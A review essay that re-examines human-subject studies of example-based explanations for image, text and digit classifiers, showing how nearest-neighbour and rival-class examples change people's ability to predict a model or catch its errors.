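In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates guess a model's predictions for new cases, which were shown without explanations. The study used two kinds of neural network, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and guessed again. The cases included as many wrong predictions as right ones, so someone who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

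One of the five kinds of explanation came from a model that classifies a case by its most similar prototype. The explanation showed that prototype and the features that made it similar. After participants studied these explanations, their accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of 9.6 points. The test therefore found no sign of learning, but it could easily have missed a modest amount.

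In a second test, participants saw a case, the model's prediction for it and the explanation. They could look at the explanation while they guessed what the model would predict after a change to the case. Here the prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.03). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them side by side with the case. That is plausible and fits the baseball experiment, but this was one of ten comparisons. If there were no real effects, at least one of ten independent comparisons would produce a p-value that low about 28% of the time.

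Without help, people seem to assume that a model will label images as they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to guess which of two labels ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had given to a photograph. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the trials. People who saw no explanation guessed its answer correctly 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, which is roughly what would happen if they mostly gave their own answer.

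Other participants saw two training photographs from each of the two classes. Overall, these examples made no significant difference to how well participants predicted the classifier's answers. The researchers drew some sets at random and chose others so that a second network, standing in for the participant, would reach the same answer as ResNet-50. The chosen sets worked better than the random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. Heat maps, by contrast, made people better at predicting the classifier's errors and somewhat worse at predicting its right answers.

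The examples helped most when the classifier was right about unfamiliar classes, such as similar breeds of terrier. Yang and colleagues think the examples gave people a working idea of these classes. If so, people learned mainly about the classes, and this improved their guesses about the classifier's answers only because the classifier was also right about them.

In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) chose examples separately for each user. They estimated which visual features the user relied on, then showed training photographs, with heat maps, for which they expected that user to doubt the model's label. In a study of 100 people, participants predicted the model's answers better with these examples than with examples from Yang and colleagues' method. Examples that conflict with what a person expects may therefore teach more about a model than typical ones.

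### Propaganda: evidence or a hint

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. The model learns 20 prototypes, which are points in its feature space, and classifies a sentence by how far it is from each one. To explain a prediction, the system shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that influenced the prediction most.

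The researchers collected 540 responses to 20 sentences, half of which the model had classified wrongly, and told participants that it was wrong half the time. In the main task, people decided for themselves whether each sentence was propaganda. They were right 59% of the time with no help and 44% when they saw five random training sentences. The table shows their accuracy when they saw the model's prediction and its five influential examples.

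| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy with prediction and examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 50% | between 44% and 59% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 84% |

Das and colleagues simulated the four models from one set of responses by varying the mix of sentences that the real model had got right and wrong. All four rows therefore come from two numbers, the 84% that people scored when the model was right and the 26% they scored when it was wrong. An even mix gives about 55%, a little below what people scored with no help. Showing people the prediction and examples helps only when the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Even at 75%, people would have scored higher by accepting every prediction.

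People did far worse on the sentences the model got wrong, although they should have improved on these too if they had used the examples as evidence of what propaganda looks like. Showing the prediction explains some of this, but participants who saw only the examples still got just 38% of those sentences right. Part of the drop may occur because the sentences a model misclassifies are also harder for people, and the researchers compared every mixture with the same 59%. Still, the simplest explanation is that the examples suggest the model's answer. They come from the prototypes that drove the prediction, so they tend to belong to the predicted class. When the model wrongly flags a sentence, the reader sees it beside examples of real propaganda and can probably find some resemblance.

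In a separate prediction task, people guessed the model's decision correctly 50% of the time when shown its influential examples and 43.3% of the time when shown random ones. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that the influential examples help people understand the model. But participants could also answer that they had no idea, and did so 8% of the time with influential examples and 23.3% of the time with random ones. When they did guess, they were right about 54% of the time with influential examples and 56% with random ones. The influential examples made people more willing to guess, but there is no sign that they made the guesses more accurate.

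### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave similar explanations to people doing a prediction task and to others making real decisions. Each person saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time. Its example-based explanation showed four plates that it supposedly treated as similar, and its rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

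In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and guessed the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. As in the baseball experiment, they would have done better by assuming that the AI was always right, which would have scored 75%.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with only its recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and explanations. The AI alone scored about 74% too, so combining it with people didn't improve on its accuracy. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, but accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong did.

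| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: guessed the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good, and missed a 15-point difference in how often people resisted the AI's errors. People's preferences would also have been misleading. Most participants in the prediction task preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while most in the decision task preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer errors with it.

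Buçinca and colleagues attribute the gap to effort. People who have to guess the AI's decision must study the explanation because they have little else to go on, while people making a decision already have a recommendation and can ignore an explanation that looks like hard work. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so people in the decision task may have skipped them and accepted the AI's answer.

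The prediction task also asked people to guess the AI's answer when they knew the correct one, while the decision task showed them the AI's answer and asked whether it was correct. An explanation can be excellent for the first task and useless for the second. Five training photographs of Myrtle Warblers would let almost anyone guess that the model answered "Myrtle Warbler", but they wouldn't help someone who can already see that answer decide whether it is right.

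The result for similar plates is encouraging, but the researchers invented the AI's mistakes, and some were easy to see. In one, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the churros with the four similar plates revealed the error. When a real classifier makes a mistake, the similar examples may look much more like the food it misclassified. Buçinca and colleagues also don't report how often people with no explanation resisted the AI's wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether the plates helped people catch errors or the ingredient lists made errors harder to catch. When 11 people thought aloud during the decision task, many said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted more of the wrong recommendations when they saw the plates.

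Recent prediction studies have tested other kinds of explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested heat maps on graphs, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested GPT-4's accounts of its own answers. Some researchers also replace human participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanations.

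*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) did include examples, in a pilot study with 33 people and photographs of birds. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The researchers counted how often this choice matched the model's. In the other task, participants saw one explanation, without the name of the predicted species, and judged whether the model was right. The last column averages their accuracy on right and wrong predictions.

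| Explanation | Choice matched the model's (guessing: 25%) | Accuracy at judging the model (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the bird matched with a training photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Prototypes | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Heat map | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| Heat map divided into parts of the bird | 33.3% | 50.8% |

People predicted the model's answer best with the two explanations that used examples, but with those explanations they were little better than chance at judging whether the answer was right. They judged that best with the ordinary heat map. So few people took part that this ranking could easily change. The 95% interval for the heat map runs from 56% to 73%, which overlaps the interval of 44% to 63% for matched parts. The explanations also came from different models, so some of the differences may be due to the mistakes each model made.

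## Checking image labels with similar photographs

Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether similar photographs help people accept an image classifier's correct labels and reject its wrong ones. In one experiment, similar photographs from the class the model predicted helped a little with everyday objects, but people who saw them missed more errors with dog breeds and birds. When the researchers replaced most of these photographs with pictures of other candidate species, people caught many more errors but also rejected more correct labels. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong.

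### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 people online. Half of them judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The other half judged labels for photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Both tests used ResNet-34, a standard classifier that labelled 73.31% of ImageNet test photographs correctly.

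Everyone saw the photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. The rest of the screen depended on the group:

- Confidence only: nothing more.
- GradCAM: a heat map computed from the classifier's last convolutional layer.
- Extremal perturbation: a heat map made by searching for the small part of the photograph that makes the classifier most confident in its label.
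- Salient object: a heat map from a separate network, which marks whatever stands out in the photograph and ignores the classifier.
- Neighbours: the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, measured in the classifier's feature space.

The salient-object map, which uses no information from the classifier, is a control for the other two heat maps. If those help only by drawing attention to the main object, the salient-object map should help just as much.

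The researchers deliberately included many difficult photographs. For each test they used 150 that the model had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial ones, altered very slightly to make the model mislabel them. They also sorted the unaltered photographs into three equal groups by how well the model's confidence score indicated whether its label was correct. In the easy group, the model was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In the medium group, its confidence was close to 50%. In the hard group, it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

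Each person answered 40 questions, ten of which had obvious answers. The researchers dropped anyone who missed any of these ten on ImageNet, or more than two on dogs, and scored the other 30 questions.

| Group | Everyday objects (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
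| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored about 67%. Every group in the dog test scored lower.

People who saw neighbours were the most accurate on everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues report that their advantage was significant over the GradCAM and salient-object groups but not over the confidence-only group, which is the most important comparison here. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of individual scores puts that 3.6-point difference right at the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.05). With dogs, neighbours lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The paper reports this as significant (p < 0.024, from a test based on ranks), but the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.10, so the harm is not certain either.

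The results for the unaltered photographs show where the differences came from.

| Test and group | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% |
| Everyday objects, neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% |
| Dog breeds, confidence only | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Dog breeds, neighbours | 79.56% | 33.01% |

With everyday objects, the people who saw neighbours judged both correct and wrong labels more accurately. With dogs, they accepted more labels of both kinds, and the increase was larger for the wrong ones.

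This makes sense given how the labels go wrong. In one of the altered photographs, the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which a bee-eater doesn't have. But when the model labels an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the neighbours are malamutes that look almost the same as the Eskimo dog. The dog test also had no absurd mistakes, because the researchers had left out 71 photographs that the model took for something other than a dog.

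Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to prior knowledge, since most people know everyday objects better than dog breeds. Their data support this only modestly. They asked participants before each trial whether they knew the class. With everyday objects, people did better on the classes they knew, by up to six points depending on the group. With dogs, people who saw neighbours did slightly worse on the breeds they knew (56.35%) than on the others (57.75%). How much the classes look alike may matter more than whether people have heard of them.

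Neighbours were also of little use against the most dangerous errors, those the model made with high confidence. When the model was wrong about an everyday object and highly confident, people with neighbours rejected 44.76% of the labels, compared with 43.16% in the confidence-only group. A judge most needs other evidence in these cases because the confidence score is misleading. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, people with neighbours rejected 88.60%, ten points more than the confidence-only group. Neighbours also seemed to help when the model was right but unsure, with people accepting 83.93% of the labels with neighbours and 75.51% without. Each percentage comes from only about a hundred answers, so the smaller differences mean very little.

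In the medium group, people shown neighbours caught slightly fewer errors than people who weren't. But Nguyen and colleagues examined the errors that people shown neighbours had missed in this group, and judged that about 63% of the photographs had debatable labels. In one, a spider was the most prominent thing in the picture and the model answered "spider", but the official label was "spider web".

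The heat maps had no clear benefit. On everyday objects, people did not do significantly better with the two maps based on the classifier than with the one that was not. On dogs, the people who saw the map not based on the classifier rejected 46.18% of wrong labels on unaltered photographs, the largest share of any group, and accepted the smallest share of correct ones (71.17%). Nguyen and colleagues think the poor quality of these maps made people distrust the model. If so, a bad explanation can help people catch errors by making them suspicious.

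Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM heat maps averaged 68.00%. These scores were similar to the lay participants', so understanding how the explanations work didn't seem to help much. But the groups were small, and no experts judged the labels with the confidence score alone.

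### The photographs that everyone saw

Even the confidence-only group saw some examples. Before every question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training photographs from that class. The classifier had recognised all three with at least 90% confidence, so they were probably fairly typical.

The experiment roughly compares near neighbours with random pictures of the predicted class, but the groups differed in other ways. The neighbour group saw six photographs in all, while the others saw three. The neighbours also appeared next to the photograph being judged, while the random pictures came on an earlier screen. The 3.6-point gain could come from the closeness of the neighbours, from the extra pictures, or from having them in view during the judgement.

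This also means the experiment can't show how much examples help compared with no examples. If the random lorikeet pictures already led many people to reject the label, the total benefit of examples could be much larger than 3.6 points. It could be smaller if the random pictures made people more willing to accept whatever label came next.

People who had seen typical malamutes did worse when they also saw the malamutes most similar to the dog in question. A nearest-neighbour search within the predicted class picks the photographs that differ least from the new one, so when the label is wrong, they are the least likely to reveal the error.

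### People with neighbours against the model alone

In ordinary use, far fewer than two thirds of the labels would be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore reweighted the results for unaltered photographs by how common each type is in the full data sets. They compared the reweighted scores with those of an automatic rule that accepts a label when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. With the best thresholds, 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs, the rule was right on 80.79% of ImageNet photographs and 81.14% of dog photographs.

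With photographs of everyday objects, people did better than the rule. The group shown only the model's confidence scored 84.79%, and the group shown neighbours scored about four points higher. With photographs of dogs, the neighbour group scored 82.88% and was the only group to beat the rule.

The neighbours reduced accuracy on dogs in the experiment, but after reweighting they were the best explanation for dogs. People who saw them accepted 73.40% of the labels on unaltered photographs, compared with 66.67% in the confidence-only group. Accepting more labels lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong but raises it when most are right.

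The win over the automatic rule on dogs is also doubtful. The reweighted scores leave out photographs with confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, about a fifth of the total, while the rule's 81.14% covers everything. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the rule's score on the same photographs as the people, but their figures are enough to work out a minimum:

1. The rule gets all the easy photographs right, because it accepts confident labels and rejects unconfident ones.
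2. It gets all the hard ones wrong for the same reason.
3. It gets at least half of the medium ones right. Either accepting all of them or rejecting all of them would achieve that much, and the best threshold did better than both.
4. Among the dog photographs included, 74.13% were easy and 20.19% were medium. The rule's score is therefore at least 74.13 + 10.10 = 84.2%.

That is higher than the 82.88% for people with neighbours. With everyday objects, the same calculation gives the rule at least 83.8%. People with neighbours still beat that by several points, but the confidence-only group's lead shrinks from four points to one at most.

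### Neighbours and matching patches for birds

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Mohammad Reza Taesiri and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with 200 species of bird. The test examined whether it helps to show people which parts of two photographs correspond, such as the two birds' heads.

The experiment used four classifiers. One was a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in the 2021 study, and people judged its labels without seeing neighbours. Another chose its label by a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs. The other two found the 50 nearest photographs, compared them with the new one patch by patch, and took a vote among the 20 that matched best. For each of these patch-based classifiers, one group of people saw only the neighbours and another also saw the matching patches. The last column of the table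 is the average of the two accuracies.

| Classifier | What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No neighbours | 89.78% | 41.22% | 65.5% |
| Vote of neighbours | Neighbours | 96.27% | 33.22% | 64.7% |
| Patch-based, version 1 | Neighbours | 92.88% | 35.37% | 64.1% |
| Patch-based, version 1 | Neighbours and matching patches | 84.94% | 50.34% | 67.6% |
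| Patch-based, version 2 | Neighbours | 92.67% | 38.78% | 65.7% |
| Patch-based, version 2 | Neighbours and matching patches | 85.99% | 53.45% | 69.7% |

People who saw neighbours without patches accepted more labels, both right and wrong, than people who saw no neighbours, and were about as accurate overall. This resembles the result for dogs. But the groups judged different classifiers, which make different mistakes, so the neighbours may not explain the whole gap. All groups also saw six photographs of the predicted species before each question, so the group without neighbours again had examples.

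Different confidence scores also complicate the comparison. When the ResNet-50 was wrong, its confidence was 75% or higher in 354 of 900 trials, compared with 71 of 885 for the vote of neighbours. People judging the ResNet-50 therefore saw misleadingly high scores much more often, and still caught more errors. That makes the neighbours look worse than they do in the table, although judges may not interpret a network's 75% and a vote of 15 out of 20 in the same way.

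The last two rows for each patch-based classifier give a much cleaner comparison, because only the explanation changed. With both classifiers, people who saw the matching patches rejected about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels and accepted 7 or 8 points fewer of the right ones. The patches may have led people to compare the birds feature by feature. They may also have made people more suspicious when the matches looked poor, as the bad heat maps seem to have done with dogs. This success is not easy to reproduce. In the 2026 pilot by Tomczyk and colleagues, people who saw matched parts of birds were little better than chance at judging the model's answers, although that study used other models and hid the name of the predicted species.

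Taesiri and colleagues also tested ImageNet photographs, and their result conflicts with the 2021 study. When people saw no neighbours, they rejected 70.28% of the ResNet-50's wrong labels. When they saw the neighbours whose vote had produced the label, they rejected only 56.19% of the wrong labels. The change of classifier may explain much of this difference. The voting classifier makes a mistake when many of a photograph's near neighbours come from the wrong class, and seeing those neighbours makes the wrong label look right. Neighbours explain this classifier more accurately than they explain a ResNet, but that doesn't make them better at helping people find its errors.

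### Photographs of rival species

The 2023 experiment with the robot Sam changed which species the neighbours came from. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that neighbours from the predicted class mislead people because they leave out similar species. In the earlier bird study, people accepted 66.8% of the wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite this figure as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels that people accepted, right or wrong.

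Sam was a ResNet-50 with a second network that re-ranked its most likely answers. The researchers randomly selected 300 of its correct predictions and 300 of its incorrect ones. Thirty-three volunteers saw each bird with five similar photographs of the predicted species. Another 27 saw each bird with one similar photograph from each of the five species the model ranked most likely, so four of the five photographs showed species other than the predicted one.

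| | Five predicted-class neighbours | One neighbour from each of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The ten-point difference in overall accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, given how much individual scores varied. People shown neighbours from the predicted class missed more than three quarters of the errors.

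Showing neighbours from rival classes probably helps because one of those classes is often the correct one. Before the re-ranking, the correct species was the ResNet-50's top choice for 85.86% of the test photographs and among its top five for 97.48%. So when its top choice was wrong, one of the next four was right about 82% of the time. A volunteer judging a wrong label would usually have seen a photograph of the correct species and could notice that it fitted better. When the label was right, the display included four photographs of other species, and these must sometimes have looked convincing too.

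Some of the improvement came from people being more cautious in general. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, gives a rough estimate of how much. In this model, the judge forms an impression of how well each label fits the picture. The impressions follow one bell curve for right labels and another for wrong labels, with equal widths but a higher average for right labels. The judge accepts any label whose impression is above a cutoff.

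The people with rival-class neighbours accepted 79.78% of right labels and rejected 49% of wrong ones. Under the model, if the people with predicted-class neighbours had raised their cutoff until they accepted the same share of right labels, they would have rejected about 40% of wrong ones without getting any better at telling the two apart. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, caution accounts for about two thirds of the 27-point gain in rejecting wrong labels, and better discrimination accounts for the rest.

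The experiment doesn't show what caused either effect, because the new display both added four rival species and removed four photographs of the predicted one. A third group that saw four random species in place of the rivals would have tested whether people become more cautious whenever the photographs show more than one species.

There was also no group without photographs. The closest substitute is the no-neighbour group in the 2022 study, which judged labels from the same ResNet-50 without the re-ranking. Its average accuracy was 65.5%, almost the same as the 64.58% with rival-class neighbours. But the 2022 group had seen six photographs of the predicted species beforehand, and Sam's remaining errors may have been harder to catch because the re-ranking had corrected some of the original ones. Still, it is quite possible that rival-class neighbours mostly undo the harm that predicted-class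 neighbours cause.

### What changes when errors are rare

About half of the labels in the 2023 experiment were wrong. In ordinary use, Sam would be right 88.59% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues don't work out what their result means at that rate, but it takes only a little arithmetic. Assume that people would go on accepting and rejecting each kind of label as often as they did in the experiment. Then

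accuracy with predicted-class neighbours = 0.8859 × 90.99% + 0.1141 × 22.28% = 83.2%

accuracy with rival-class neighbours = 0.8859 × 79.78% + 0.1141 × 49.31% = 76.3%.

The ranking has reversed, and accepting every label would be right 88.59% of the time, more often than either. The table shows the same calculation as mistakes per 1,000 labels, of which 886 are right and 114 are wrong.

| Policy | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | All mistakes |
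|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 114 | 114 |
| Judge with predicted-class neighbours | 80 | 89 | 169 |
| Judge with rival-class neighbours | 179 | 58 | 237 |

Using rival-class neighbours instead of predicted-class neighbours prevents 31 missed errors but causes 99 false alarms (rejections of right labels). Rival-class neighbours are therefore worth using only if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The two mistakes are probably about equally bad in an app that tells walkers what bird they are looking at, but in a survey of an endangered species, a false record could be much worse than asking an expert to check a photograph again.

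Rival-class neighbours would also win on plain accuracy if the model made more errors. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, they do better when

27.03 × e > 11.21 × (1 − e),

where 27.03 and 11.21 are the differences in percentage points between the two groups on wrong and right labels. This gives e > 29.3%. Some of the weaker bird classifiers in the same paper were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, so the condition isn't far-fetched. But weaker models also make more obvious mistakes, and people might respond to those differently.

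Accepting every label stops being the most accurate policy at almost the same point, when about 29% of labels are wrong. Above that, using rival-class neighbours is best. Predicted-class neighbours, the usual choice in such studies, are hardly ever the best of the three. The same is true if we keep Sam's real accuracy and vary how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm. If a missed error is more than about 12 times as bad, it is better to reject every label and send all the photographs to an expert.

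At Sam's real accuracy, only about 24% of the labels that people rejected would be wrong with either kind of neighbour. Rival-class neighbours would more than double the number of rejections, from 105 to 235 per 1,000. An expert who had to check them would find more than twice as many errors, but would also waste time on more than twice as many correct labels.

All of this assumes that people's behaviour would stay the same, which is unlikely to be quite true. Someone who uses Sam for a month and finds that it is nearly always right would probably start to accept more labels, which would reduce false alarms but let more errors through. Only an experiment with about 11% errors could test this reliably, and it would need many more trials to include enough errors.

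### Do people like to see a counterexample?

A designer who measured only people's opinions might never try rival-class neighbours. In *Cases are King*, Gates and colleagues expected a counterexample to improve an explanation by showing where the nearest neighbour stops being a good guide. Their task had only two possible answers, over or under the alcohol limit, so a counterexample was a rival-class neighbour.

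The researchers were surprised to find that adding one to the nearest neighbour lowered people's ratings for convincingness (p = 0.026) and trust (p = 0.032). After they adjusted for whether the prediction was correct and how similar the neighbour was, people also gave lower ratings for how well the explanation helped them judge the system's decision (p = 0.023). The differences were only about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and people still rated every kind of explanation favourably on average.

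These ratings are consistent with the bird experiment, in which rival-class neighbours also made people less willing to accept the model's predictions. Trust fell more when the model was wrong, so the neighbours helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Gates and colleagues mention an earlier trial with a broadly similar result, in which counterexamples were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect but made little difference overall.

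The same could have happened with the drinkers. Gates and colleagues report that whether the prediction was correct affected the ratings, but they don't report whether this effect was stronger when people saw a counterexample.

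## Misread digits: how similar examples change the look of an error

Eoin Kenny, Courtney Ford, Mark Keane and colleagues, mostly at University College Dublin, ran a series of experiments on handwritten digits. Almost everyone can read digits, so people hardly need an explanation to see that a neural network has mistaken a 6 for a 1. The first experiments therefore mostly measured how wrong such mistakes seemed. People rated the network's mistakes as slightly more correct when they saw similar digits from the training data. Later experiments used digits from an Indian script that the participants didn't know. Participants missed many of the mistakes in these experiments, and how many they missed depended on which examples they saw.

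### The twin system

The familiar digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. A neural network classified them, and a separate nearest-neighbour search found examples in the network's training data to explain its predictions. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) call this pairing of network and search a twin system in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*.

The search uses a distance that depends on the network's weights. To score each possible answer, the network's last layer multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight and adds up the results:

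score for "1" = x₁ × w₁ + x₂ × w₂ + … + a constant.

Each product is one number's contribution to the score. The twin compares lists of these contributions, whereas an ordinary search would compare the x's themselves. A number that hardly affects the answer therefore has little effect on which examples count as similar.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and 0.1 for "1", and the network classifies all three digits below as "1".

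| Digit | Numbers | Contributions to "1" | Distance by numbers | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digit | (4, 3) | (8, 0.3) | | |
| Stored digit A | (4, 8) | (8, 0.8) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Stored digit B | (2, 3) | (4, 0.3) | 2 | 4 |

An ordinary search would show B, but the twin shows A, which differs from the new digit only on the number that barely counts towards "1".

This partly answers Dodge's objection that neighbours don't show how the model decides, although the network still doesn't look up any stored digits. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared several ways of weighting the search, and this one found the neighbours that best matched the network's predictions. Keane and colleagues take such matches as evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making. They also note that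 weighting by the predicted class tends to retrieve digits that the network put in that class, so some of the agreement comes from the weighting itself. A judge is therefore, in effect, shown predicted-class neighbours.

### How wrong a mistake seems

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants rated how correct the network's classifications were, from 1 to 5. One group saw similar digits chosen by the twin system, and a control group got no explanation.

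| Average rating of the network's mistakes | Similar digits | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |

In 2021 Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane published three more studies in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports that, again, people who saw examples rated mistakes as more correct but still recognised them as mistakes, and that ratings of right classifications didn't change. The same team used the same kind of task both times, so this isn't an independent check.

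The examples did not improve people's overall opinion of the network. In the 2020 experiments, once more than about 4% of the classifications were wrong, people trusted the network less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable. That is a low error rate, but participants could easily read the digits and would have noticed most of the errors. Keane and colleagues say that in the 2021 studies, examples didn't soften people's negative view of a model that made errors.

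### Understanding or persuasion

The researchers think the examples show how the network could have been misled. Someone who sees a 6 with a very narrow loop next to three similar-looking 1s can understand the mistake and judge it less harshly, while still knowing that the digit is a 6. The examples may instead have persuaded some people that the label was right, as they seem to have done with birds. Only persuasion would matter to someone who has to accept or reject the label, because a person who finds an error understandable has still detected it.

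All the averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale, which favours the first interpretation. But an average would rise by 0.2 if one rating in five moved from 1 to 2, which would mean nobody was fooled, or if one in twenty moved from 1 to 5, which would mean people went from firmly rejecting 5% of the mistakes to fully accepting them. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how many mistakes each group accepted.

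Another result counts against the researchers' interpretation. Participants also rated how reasonable the classifications were, and the examples did not change these ratings for mistakes. If the examples had helped people see how the network was misled, these ratings should have risen. Instead, the examples changed how correct the mistakes seemed. That looks a little more like persuasion, although participants may not have separated the two questions as clearly as the researchers did.

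Ratings for right classifications did not change, but this is weak evidence that examples don't make people agree with everything, because those ratings probably had little room to rise. In Ford and Keane's later study, people who saw examples gave right classifications of familiar digits an average of 4.8 out of 5.

A label that counts as wrong is sometimes partly right. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) reports a study in which 163 people saw 24 of a network's mistakes on ImageNet photographs, along with 8 correct classifications. In one mistake, the network labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". Everyone saw a nearest neighbour for each photograph. For half of the mistakes, a box also marked the part of the photograph that had influenced the network and the matching part of the neighbour.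 For the pie, the box drew attention to the lemon. A person who then rates "lemon" as more correct has noticed something true about the picture, so it would be odd to say the box persuaded them.

The statistical evidence that the boxes changed people's ratings is thin. In the main comparison, one set of twelve photographs with boxes got higher ratings than a different set with boxes (1.93 against 1.77). Because both sets had boxes, this is a difference between photographs, and Kenny and colleagues note that the first set got higher ratings in general. When they looked separately at the ambiguous mistakes, the average rating in one of the two sets was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.

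In the digit experiments, similar examples fairly consistently made errors look slightly less bad, but the experiments don't show why. This effect probably matters little as long as people can read the digit themselves.

### Digits that people can't read

Ford and Keane had 96 native English speakers from the USA, the UK and Ireland each judge both MNIST digits and unfamiliar digits in Kannada, a script from the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first saw an average image of each digit with its name. They then rated 21 classifications from each script, 12 right and 9 wrong, each shown with three neighbours from the twin system.

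| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right classifications | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right classifications identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on a right classification | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on a wrong classification | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

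To calculate the percentages, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "right" and a rating of 1 or 2 as "wrong". They seem to have excluded neutral ratings, because their totals for right classifications are slightly smaller than the number of answers they collected. If they did the same for wrong classifications, people who gave a wrong Kannada label a non-neutral rating judged it "right" 57% of the time.

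People failed to identify 23% of the mistakes on familiar digits, even though the average of 2.15 suggests disagreement. Some of these digits may have been ambiguous, but the result also matters for the earlier question of persuasion, because it shows that an average near 2 doesn't mean everyone spotted the error.

People could compare the shapes of Kannada digits but didn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, and three close neighbours from the predicted class don't show them this. A reader of Arabic numerals knows that a 2 may or may not have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top makes it something else.

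Ford and Keane's experiment had no group without examples, so it can't support their conclusions that examples helped non-experts with correct classifications and didn't help them detect errors. It shows only that people given examples do much worse on an unfamiliar script than on a familiar one. The examples might have helped a little, done nothing or made performance worse.

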